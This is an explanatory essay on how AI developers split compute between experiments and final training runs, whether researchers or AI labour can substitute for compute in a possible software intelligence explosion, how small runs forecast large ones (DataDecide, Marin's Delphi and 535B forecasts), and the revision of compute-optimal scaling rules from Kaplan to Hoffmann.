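MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP needed to train each released model. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining, with lower values for reinforcement learning. Companies pay for training some months before a release, so they set the release period one quarter later than the spending period.

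A single model can change these estimates a lot. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train, and the middle estimate of $18 million is about 40% of the company's total spending on final training runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to 12.2%, although this calculation still includes the research spending on those models.

The OpenAI figure covers 2024 and comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. According to press reports on documents OpenAI had shown investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research costs spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If the costs were spread over three years, the total is $6 billion and the share spent on final runs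 falls to 8%. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

Most of OpenAI's final-run spending seems to have gone to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even at the top of the range, final runs would account for about a quarter of the $5 billion.

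The other 77 to 90% of spending at the three companies went to running experiments, generating synthetic data, and training models that the companies never released. The amount spent on each is not public.

These are also shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP probably differ. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while engineers fix a failed job, but companies work hard to keep them busy during a final run. If OpenAI's chips ran at 30% utilisation in final runs and 15% the rest of the time, final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

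### Projects that published their accounts

Hugging Face used 276,480 GPU-hours for the main pretraining run of SmolLM3, its 3-billion-parameter model. It used another 161,280 GPU-hours outside that run, with 115,200 going to more than 100 ablations and 46,080 to debugging and a restart. At $2 per GPU-hour, the main run cost about $550,000 and the rest about $320,000. The average ablation took at most 1,150 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of the main run, so the ablations used a lot of compute only because there were so many of them.

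The Allen Institute for AI has published similar figures for two generations of its OLMo models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers the earlier generation, which had up to 13 billion parameters. It reports 813 development runs that took 680,000 GPU-hours. Development here means everything before the final runs, including searches for good settings, ablations and failed runs. Development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and the final runs used 913, so development accounted for about a third of the total.

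*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) did the same for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 82% of the compute, or 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours. The paper describes this as a rise from about 50%, but the electricity figures in the earlier paper imply that the share was then about a third.

The table shows how much each stage of training contributed. Mid-training is a short stage after the main part of pretraining that uses carefully selected text. Here it includes training on longer texts.

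| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Share for development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and choice of data | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Training on better and worse answers | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 115,000 | 91.8% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 82.2% |

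The second row is an example of a short finding that took a lot of compute. The data experiments produced essentially a list of datasets and their proportions, which fits in a few lines of a settings file. Developing the list and the rest of the mid-training recipe took 2.4 million GPU-hours, or $4.8 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Using the recipe in the final runs took 62,000 GPU-hours.

The total excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours that the institute used to generate synthetic data on a supercomputer with a different type of chip. But GPU-hours overstate how much computation the chips did in some stages. During reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model spent about 75% of the time waiting for other chips to generate the model's answers.

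The 82% for Olmo 3 falls within the 77 to 90% range that Denain and Wu found for companies, and Morrison and colleagues see this as independent support. The agreement is encouraging, but Morrison and colleagues measured GPU-hours for one family of models and left out synthetic data, while Denain and Wu estimated the spending of whole companies and included synthetic data.

Hugging Face used a much smaller share of its compute for development, 37%. Its accounts leave out post-training, and development took over 90% of Olmo 3's compute in that stage. But this explains little of the gap, because Olmo 3's share for pretraining and mid-training alone is 79%. A more likely reason is that Hugging Face saved compute by starting with a working recipe from its previous model and choosing a standard architecture that other developers had tested.

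Automated research makes failed attempts easier to count, because a program can log every one. *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared two searches in which a language model repeatedly proposed changes to the training code of a 185-million-parameter model. Both searches used the same total compute. The first tested every proposal by training the model on the full dataset, and none of the 70 proposals improved accuracy by the required 1% relative to the baseline. The second tested 500 proposals on small parts of the data and only the 39 most promising on the full dataset, and 13 of those 39 met the requirement. The best raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

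Peng and colleagues say a complete search takes "thousands of GPU-hours". This fits a rough estimate from 6ND. If each full run reads about 100 billion tokens, it takes 77 GPU-hours, and 70 runs take about 5,400. A traditional paper might have reported only the best design and its baseline, which together would account for about 3% of that compute. Morrison and colleagues expect automated research to further increase the compute used for development.

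### Whether good ideas are cheap

High spending on research doesn't prove that good ideas need a lot of compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in November 2025 that major ideas in the field needed few chips. The Transformer supports his argument, since Barnett notes that its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight GPUs. At the usual prices, all their experiments would now cost less than $60.

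The Transformer is one of several such cases. Barnett's catalogue lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and nine of them took a negligible amount of compute. Nearly all nine are more efficient ways to do the same calculation, such as splitting a model across many chips. They don't change what the model learns, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. About half of the 36, including these nine, took no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019.

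In Barnett's table, 18 of the 36 innovations took less than 1e21 FLOP each, which would cost under $1,400. Together they account for about 0.2% of the compute in the catalogue. Seven others took more than 1e23 FLOP each and account for nearly 80%.

The experiments in all 36 papers took about 1.5e24 FLOP in total. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3e24 FLOP for its final run. The papers cover about ten years of research at many organisations, yet their experiments used less than half as much compute as one final run of a model that relies on many of them. The three companies in Denain and Wu's study spent roughly three to nine times as much on compute for the rest of their research as on final runs. Most of that compute must have gone to something other than the kind of experiments that introduce a successful idea in a paper.

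Much of it probably went to ideas that didn't work. Barnett catalogued only innovations that developers adopted, and nobody knew in advance which ones those would be. A better estimate of the price of a successful idea is

compute per success = compute per test ÷ share of tests that succeed

Zhao and colleagues found that two out of 19 changes to the Transformer succeeded. At that rate, researchers need nine or ten tests for each success. Finding a change that also works in a larger model takes even more testing.

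Barnett's catalogue leaves out failed attempts, much of the later work on larger models, improvements to later training stages, and anything that companies keep secret. So he treats his figures as a lower limit on the compute that researchers used. The amount they needed could have been lower than his figures, because people with fewer chips would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

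The same uncertainty affects the trend. Excluding the nine innovations with negligible compute, the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and five of the seven largest amounts date from 2024. If this growth continued, the median would reach 1e24 FLOP in 2028, which would cost $1.4 million at current prices. Easy ideas may be running out, or ideas may now need testing on larger models. Researchers may also be using larger clusters because they now have them. Barnett found that papers from teams with more hardware used more FLOP, which fits all three explanations.

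Experiments that use few FLOP in total can still require a lot of hardware. One of the nine innovations with negligible compute was a way of combining several methods for splitting a model across chips. The tests were short, but the researchers needed hardware as powerful as about 480 H100s. A university group could easily pay for that many FLOP and still have no access to a cluster that large.

In an internal email from OpenAI's early years, which later became public, the writer attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly and saw much less value in running many experiments at once. The writer argued that a university lab could compete with Google when a large cluster could only run more experiments in parallel. Once hundreds of chips could work on a single experiment, the writer said, the smallest cluster needed to compete became 10 to 100 times larger.

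The 95% figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but it can be reconciled with Sutskever's point. Eight chips were enough to invent the Transformer and show that it translated well, but not to find out how well it would work with a thousand times more compute. Its performance at that scale is a large part of why people now call it a major idea.

Barnett concludes that limiting compute alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow improvements in training methods. His catalogue shows that many useful ideas could still have been invented under strict limits. It is much less clear whether developers could have identified the useful ideas without larger experiments.

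### Whether more researchers can replace compute

It isn't clear how much faster AI companies would make progress if they could hire a million excellent researchers but couldn't buy another chip. The question has become important because AI systems now do some of the research. Some people expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the methods used to train AI, the resulting systems do better research, and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. A common objection is that these systems would soon have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

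Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let K be the compute available for research and L the amount of research labour, both equal to 1 today. If the two are equally important at the start, a standard formula for the speed of progress is

speed = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, progress then can't exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's speed, however many researchers there are. That limit is 2 times today's speed at σ = 0.5, about 5 times at 0.7, 32 times at 0.83 and 1,000 times at 0.91. There is no limit when σ is 1 or more.

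One estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar, even unlimited AI researchers would make progress only about 5 times faster. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this is much too low. He argues that the economic estimates come from small changes in the ratio of labour to capital, often about twofold, and that they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Good researchers can also design better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop them early, which has no close equivalent in a factory. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute would hold research back only after labour had grown by several orders of magnitude.

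Davidson also points out that experiments need less compute as training methods improve. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of performance, researchers can run twice as many experiments at that level with the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson answers that progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips.

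This argument is reasonable but inconclusive, because over the same ten years companies hired many more researchers and total compute grew enormously, and either could have made up for the loss. Small experiments can also mislead when a method's advantage changes with model size. Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

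A reply to his post raises a more basic problem with the formula, which treats labour and compute alike. If a fixed amount of compute limits the gain from extra researchers to about 5 times, a fixed number of researchers must also limit the gain from extra compute to about 5 times. Suppose an AI company had all of today's staff but only one person with an abacus to do the calculations. The formula implies that switching to modern chips would speed up its research only about fivefold, which is absurd. So σ can't have the same low value over such a wide range, and an estimate from factories is weak evidence of what a thousandfold increase in research labour would do.

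In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They collected data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. They assumed that when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use σ% more compute per employee, which let them estimate σ from prices and staffing. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

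They then divided each company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models, to get the number of large experiments it could run. Compute had become much cheaper, but models had grown so fast that the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments. This time the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace large experiments at all.

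The same data gives two very different answers, so the question remains open, and the data has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their estimates would be the same for any constant ratio, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. The second estimate is especially doubtful because, as they acknowledge, the assumption fixes the number of large experiments for the whole period. The OLMo figures suggest the ratio can change quickly. Between the two generations of models, development went from using about half as much as the final runs to more than four times as much, although the first figure is for electricity and the second is for GPU-hours.

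*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, 2026) models two effects of a 1% improvement in training methods. It can make the next improvement harder or easier to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, which lets them contribute more to research. If the two effects together raise the amount of improvement per year by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. A shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the second effect, because more capable AI systems would still have to wait for results.

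*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model from October 2026, covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour. It leaves limits on experimental compute to future research, so it doesn't show how much compute goes into finding what works. In the model, progress accelerates by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on how much AI tools reportedly help engineers. The paper also suggests that this figure has been rising recently, so the model doesn't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

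Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would most like AI companies to publish, including how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that help with research. These figures would show what companies chose to buy, but not how well researchers can replace compute. To measure that, a company could randomly assign some teams more chips and others more people, then compare how many of each group's improvements still work in the next large model.

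## When small experiments can stand in for large ones

A developer with 25 candidate training texts and enough compute for one full-size run has to choose among the texts using smaller runs. These runs only need to rank the texts correctly, not predict how good the final model will be. To plan an expensive run, the developer also wants an estimate of the finished model's loss or test scores. Researchers have tested small experiments for both purposes, and the results, at least for loss, are better than the reversals described earlier might suggest.

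### Ranking training texts with small models

The simplest procedure is to train one small model on each candidate training text, or corpus, and choose the corpus whose model scores best. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this gives the right answer. They assembled 25 corpora by filtering and mixing well-known web collections in different ways. On each corpus they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter and three random seeds. This made 1,050 models, although at every size except the largest, they stopped the runs for the second and third seeds a quarter of the way through.

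The study is useful mainly because of its largest models. Developers normally train only the winner of their small tests at full size, so they never find out whether one of the losers would have done better. Magnusson and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on every corpus, three times each. By the 6ND estimate, those 75 runs took 4.5e22 FLOP, which would cost about $60,000 at the usual prices, so it was fairly expensive to find out how far small experiments can be trusted.

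The 25 corpora form 300 possible pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the small models favoured the corpus with the higher average score at 1 billion parameters. They call the result decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs in the right order / all pairs

Ranking the 25 corpora with 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the 300 pairs in the right order and roughly 60 pairs in the wrong order. Guessing would get about 50% right. One run of that size takes 2.25% of the compute of a full-size run, so testing all 25 corpora once costs about $470, compared with $21,000 at full size.

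Most of the mistakes probably involve corpora of similar quality, where a wrong choice does little harm. Some pairs may have no clear winner. For some corpora, scores on most of the tests varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, even at 1 billion parameters. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

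Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve to each corpus's results at three or more model sizes and extending it to 1 billion parameters. None led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. A likely reason is that each fitted curve adds its own error. If the curves for different corpora are roughly parallel, the order at one size is already correct, so fitting can't improve it.

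Curves should help more when they cross, but the largest models in the study may be too small for many of them to do so. In the filtering experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a ranking at the smallest size would have put most of the filters ahead of the unfiltered text, but the unfiltered text eventually beat them all in larger models. So we can't assume that an 80% success rate at 1 billion parameters would hold at 100 billion.

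The compute needed for a useful prediction also depends heavily on the benchmark. Researchers could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of easier school science questions, with five orders of magnitude less compute than a full-size run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, their decisions were hardly better than guessing until they used partly trained versions of the full-size models. On other benchmarks, small experiments were uninformative up to some level of compute, after which predictions steadily improved.

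### Measures that work on very small models

Small models get most hard questions wrong, so their scores barely differ. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 5% to the right answer on a multiple-choice question and 30% to the most likely wrong answer. Training on a better corpus raises the probability of the right answer to 15%. The model still chooses the wrong answer, so its score doesn't change, even though the probability of the right answer has tripled.

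Magnusson and colleagues found that continuous measures of this kind predicted the full-size ranking at least as well as right-or-wrong scores, and often much better. They still ranked the full-size models by right-or-wrong scores. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, decision accuracy rose above 80% with 0.01% of the compute of a full-size run. That is enough to train a model with about 10 million parameters in two and a half minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation. The gain fits the finding in *Signal and Noise* that probabilities are far less noisy than scores.

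On five of the ten multiple-choice tests, the most useful measures for small models didn't penalise wrong answers. One was the probability of the right answer alone. Another was the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong. This total may help because a very small model may learn what answers in a subject look like before it learns which ones are correct. A corpus that teaches what answers look like faster may also teach which are correct faster.

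Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended the idea to problems that need a long solution. They give the model a solution written by a human expert or a much stronger model, and look at the probabilities it assigns when predicting each next token. Because the model doesn't have to write anything, the method can be used on models far too weak to solve the problem.

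They calculate ten quantities from these probabilities, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely ones. They average each quantity over the solution in eight ways, for instance by giving rare tokens more weight. This makes 80 measures, all from one pass through the text. Their best measure ranked the 25 DataDecide corpora as well as ordinary benchmark scores did with about 10,000 times as much compute.

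When researchers choose the best of 80 measures, its success is partly luck. Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much. Patel and colleagues compared each measure's ranking of finished models with the models' ranking on six hard benchmarks. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The best single measure reached 0.62 when they chose it using the results of all six benchmarks. When they chose it on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, the average fell to 0.54.

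A measure that works for one decision may also fail at another. The rBridge method weights a small model's errors by the probabilities an expert model assigns to the same tokens. Before Patel and colleagues' paper, it had the best results for ranking the DataDecide corpora. When they used it to rank finished models from different developers, the correlation was only 0.33, slightly worse than the 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text.

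### Extending a curve by a factor of 300

Ranking can show which corpus to use without giving any idea of the loss a large run will reach. For that, researchers fit a scaling law to small runs and extend it. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University in 2024 and trains its models in public view, tested how far this can go with a set of models called Delphi. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of these models, describes the approach, which works roughly as follows:

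1. Fix a recipe that converts any compute budget into a complete set of hyperparameters.
2. At each of several budgets from 3e18 to 3e20 FLOP, train models of different sizes, and give the larger ones less text so that all of them use the same compute.
3. Find the lowest loss at each budget and fit a curve through these points.
4. Extend the curve to 1e21, 1e22 and 1e23 FLOP, train models there and compare.

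The documented model shows why the second step uses so many runs. It has 6.7 billion parameters but trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter, so it is much too large for its compute budget. It would not be useful as a product, but a poor result from a model that is too large helps locate the best size.

The largest run had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast Marin had published beforehand. At the usual prices, that run would cost about $125,000, while each of the largest runs used for the fit would cost about $420.

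An invented example shows how accurate the curve has to be. Suppose the loss is 1.6 + 1.0 × (C/C₀)^−0.1, where C₀ is the compute of the largest fitted run. With 300 times as much compute, the loss is 2.165. If the true exponent were −0.105, the loss would be 2.149, which is 0.7% lower. To predict the loss to within 0.2%, researchers would need to know the exponent to within a little over 1% of its value, even if they knew the 1.6 and the 1.0 exactly.

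Such a fit is possible only if the large runs are as well tuned as the small ones. Otherwise, the real losses will bend away from the curve. To keep the large runs well tuned, Delphi's recipe uses rules related to muP and an extra correction for training length, which multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion / tokens)^0.3. For 600 billion tokens, this correction alone cuts the rate to about a fifth. The optimizer also keeps the overall size of most parameter matrices fixed at its starting value, so there is no weight decay to tune.

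A forecast fitted to small runs depends most on the largest of them. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page about continuing to train Delphi models on other mixtures of text, lets readers remove those runs from the fit. The forecasts for 1e21 and 1e22 FLOP get worse when the fit stops at 2e20 FLOP instead of 3e20, and the fit fails when it is limited to still smaller runs. Skipping the largest of the small runs to save compute can therefore ruin the forecast.

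### Why Marin publishes its forecasts in advance

A researcher who fits a curve after a large run has finished has to make many choices, such as the formula, the range of model sizes, and which failed runs to leave out. Even an honest researcher will tend to stop adjusting when the curve passes close to the known result. If the forecast is published before the run finishes, the result can't influence these choices, and a bad miss is hard to hide.

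In spring 2026 Marin preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them used per token. The run took about 1e23 FLOP and reached a lower loss than predicted (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The result was within 1% of the prediction (Hall 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*), so the final loss must have been between about 2.23 and 2.25. A second mixture-of-experts model, Snowball, which has 67 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, also came within 1% of its target.

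By Qiu and colleagues' conversion, a 1% error in loss corresponds to about 18% of compute, and Delphi's 0.2% error to about 3%. Forecasts this accurate are good enough for deciding whether a large run is worth its price, but not always for choosing between two methods. The disputed speedups of 1.1 and 1.4 for Muon differ by less than 1.5% in loss, so two forecasts with errors of 1% each could easily put the wrong method ahead. The comparison would be more reliable if both forecasts tended to miss in the same direction.

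Marin's largest test so far is a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them used per token, trained on 18 trillion tokens. By 6ND this takes 2.5e24 FLOP. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the learning rate formula that the team fitted to smaller runs:

learning rate = 0.087571 × tokens^−0.3461 × width^−0.3448 × √(tokens per step)

With a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per step, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00076 for the parts of the model that use Adam and 13/3 times that for the parts that use a version of Muon. Searching for the best value at this size would take too much compute, so the formula has to be right.

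The team again published a forecast based on runs 300 times smaller. It predicted the score on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring loss. In early September, Hall said the run was going "almost boringly well" and matching the predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026.

But this forecast is a weaker test than the one for Delphi. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), an announcement by the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, calls the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. The team did change the mixture of training text partway through, and later lengthened the passages the model reads. If the model beats the forecast, these improvements will make it hard to tell whether the scaling law was accurate, too pessimistic, or too optimistic. A result worse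 than the forecast would be much easier to interpret.

All of these successes also come from one team with closely related recipes. Dial explains that the team was reluctant to depart from the design of its two earlier mixture-of-experts runs, since any large change would have meant giving up the evidence that the design trains stably. That was sensible for an expensive run with a deadline, but it means the forecasts are evidence about designs close to ones the team had already tested. A new architecture would need its own series of small runs.

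### Using models that others have trained

Researchers can avoid training models by studying the hundreds that developers have already released. Ruan and colleagues (2024), cited by Patel and colleagues, introduced an approach called observational scaling laws, which starts from a table of benchmark scores for many public models. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a few underlying measures of general ability can summarise most of the table. Within one family of models, these measures rise fairly regularly with training compute. The approach assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into these abilities, which lets researchers put all the families on a common curve.

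Using released models gives researchers far larger models than they could train themselves, and it can work well for prediction. It is harder to learn what caused a good score because, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, released models differ in data, optimizer and design all at once. Suppose models whose training data is 20% computer code reason better than those with 5%. If the first group is also newer, its developers probably used better-filtered text, more tokens per parameter and a better learning rate schedule. A regression can adjust only for disclosed differences, and many developers disclose little about their data.

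The number of models can also overstate the evidence. Ten models from one developer may share nearly all of their training text and code, so for a question about training text they provide little more evidence than one model would. DataDecide avoided both problems by changing only the corpus, which is why it needed more than a thousand new models.

Confounding matters less to someone who only wants to choose between finished models, because they don't need to know whether a model is good because of its data or its size. Patel and colleagues tested this with 18 reasoning models from six families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained a simple ranking formula on their 80 measures and on known scores from four benchmarks, then used it to rank the models on the other two. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order.

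That figure may make the formula look somewhat better than it is. In each trial the researchers built the formula from a random 60% of the models but tested it on all 18, so most of the models it was tested on had been used to build it, even though the benchmarks were new. A completely new family of models would be a harder test.

### From loss to abilities

People who use a language model care about what it can do, and a forecast of its loss answers that question only indirectly. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the usual scaling laws for loss don't model performance on individual tasks accurately. They proposed a forecast in two steps. Researchers first use model size and the amount of data to predict the loss on the text of a task's answers, and then use that loss to predict the score. The second step usually has the form

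score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the task loss and a, b, k and L₀ are fitted numbers. The score stays near b while the loss is high, rises quickly around L₀ and then levels off near a + b.

This curve can turn a small error in the task loss into a large error in the predicted score. On a test with four choices per question, if b is 25%, a is 70% and k is 10, an error of 0.02 in the task loss around L₀ changes the predicted score by about 3.5 percentage points. A worse problem arises if all the small models have a loss well above L₀, because their scores are then all close to 25% and don't indicate where the rise will begin.

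Marin faced this problem with Delphi, where right-or-wrong scores stayed near chance below about 1e21 FLOP. The team used its own small runs to forecast the probabilities that larger models would assign to correct answers, then converted those probabilities into scores with a curve fitted to models from outside the suite. The method combines controlled experiments with observational data, and the conversion is reliable only if the relationship between probabilities and scores is much the same for Delphi models as for the outside models.

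Studies differ on how often such forecasts succeed. Patel and colleagues cite Lourie and colleagues (2025), who found that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably. They also cite a study by Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, which first appeared in December 2025. The Apple team fitted scores directly to training compute, without using loss as an intermediate step, and found that a simple formula described accuracy on a range of benchmarks. The team also extended the formula to different numbers of tokens per parameter and to programming tests in which a model gets several attempts.

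These findings are compatible. Training all models with one recipe and measuring the final checkpoint at each budget removes many causes of irregular curves, whereas Lourie and colleagues' result concerns the scaling laws that researchers meet in practice, across many tasks and setups. A smooth curve in one controlled series therefore doesn't guarantee one for a new task. For the PaLM scores that first fell and then rose, no formula fitted below the turning point would have predicted the rise.

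Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would now miss much of what makes a model useful. In late 2026 OpenAI published perplexities for its pretrained models (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, and the commentary credits nearly all of that progress to training after pretraining and to the shift to reasoning models. However, OpenAI acknowledges that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and a change in how its models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison.

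### Faults that small runs miss

When Hugging Face ran small tests of changes for SmolLM3, its engineers ruled out any change that did harm. If a change helped, they still wanted to see it work over a longer run before relying on it.

The rule saves compute by dropping changes early, which usually makes sense because most of them fail. But it will wrongly reject any method whose advantage appears only at larger scale, such as using unfiltered text in Mohri and colleagues' experiments. A company will rarely lose much this way if its planned model is just a few times larger than its test models, but it might if the planned model is a thousand times larger.

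Following the rule couldn't prevent a fault in Hugging Face's own software. After training on 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse than the engineers expected from its smaller predecessor's performance at a similar stage. They traced the problem to how the training program split the model across chips. Each chip had used the same random seed, so parts of the model that should have started with different random values started with the same ones. A model that fits on one chip can't have this fault. The engineers fixed it and started again, discarding about a tenth of the full run, or roughly 25,000 GPU-hours.

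Marin had a similar experience with an earlier model. Its recipe had worked at 8 billion parameters, and the team used it with few changes for a model with 32 billion. According to Marin's retrospective on that run, training went largely as expected for about 70,000 steps, or some 2.3 trillion tokens, although with many more sudden jumps in the loss than before. Training then became unstable, and the team had to change the architecture in the middle of the run to rescue it.

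Before launching the 535-billion-parameter model, Dial looked for faults nobody had anticipated. One numerical error affected about one run in ten, and in those runs it occurred about once every 10,000 steps. A 1,000-step test would have had roughly a 1% chance of showing it. The full run had about 390,000 steps, so if it had been affected, the error would have occurred about 39 times.

Small runs can reveal some of these faults if researchers deliberately use settings more extreme than the planned ones. The model's table for converting tokens into numbers seemed to train normally with the new optimizer at the planned learning rate, where the largest spike in its error signals was about 6 times the typical value. When Dial raised the rate by 20%, the largest spike grew to about 60 times the typical value, and at 40% above the planned rate it was about 700 times. The team moved the table to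 a different optimizer. Each test used only 9e18 FLOP, which would cost about $13.

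## Six years of revising one rule: how to divide compute between model size and data

When researchers extrapolate from small runs to large ones, a mistake in the small runs can end up in the design of very expensive models. This happened with the rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed a rule in 2020 that influenced several of the largest models of the next two years. Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it in 2022 with a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Since then, other researchers have worked out why the first rule was wrong and found several mistakes in the work behind the second.

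### The two rules

Both studies looked for the model size that gives the lowest loss for a training budget of C FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so their result implies that the number of tokens grows as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens both grow as about C^0.5.

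With 1,000 times as much compute, the first rule implies 1,000^0.73, or about 155, times as many parameters and only 6.5 times as much data, while the second implies about 32 times as much of each. Starting from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the first rule leads to 155 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. The second leads to 32 billion parameters and 630 billion tokens.

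Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so it is best to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levels off. Hoffmann and colleagues agreed that training should stop before the loss levels off, but concluded that it should continue for much longer than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended.

### Models built on the first rule

The first rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024). The table lists four of these models, and its last column, which is calculated, shows how large a model the same compute could have trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

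| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 52 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |

Developers didn't follow the formula exactly. For Gopher's compute budget, it gives roughly 500 to 800 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, so DeepMind's choice of 280 billion was fairly cautious. Many teams kept the number of training tokens at GPT-3's 300 billion and made the model larger.

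### How 400 models gave a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes, each for four different lengths, and looked up which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave 0.50.
2. They chose nine budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one, as Marin later did for Delphi. They plotted loss against the logarithm of model size, fitted a parabola for each budget and took its lowest point as the best size. This gave 0.49.
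3. They fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and the other letters are fitted numbers. The best model size then grows with an exponent of β/(α + β), which came to 0.46.

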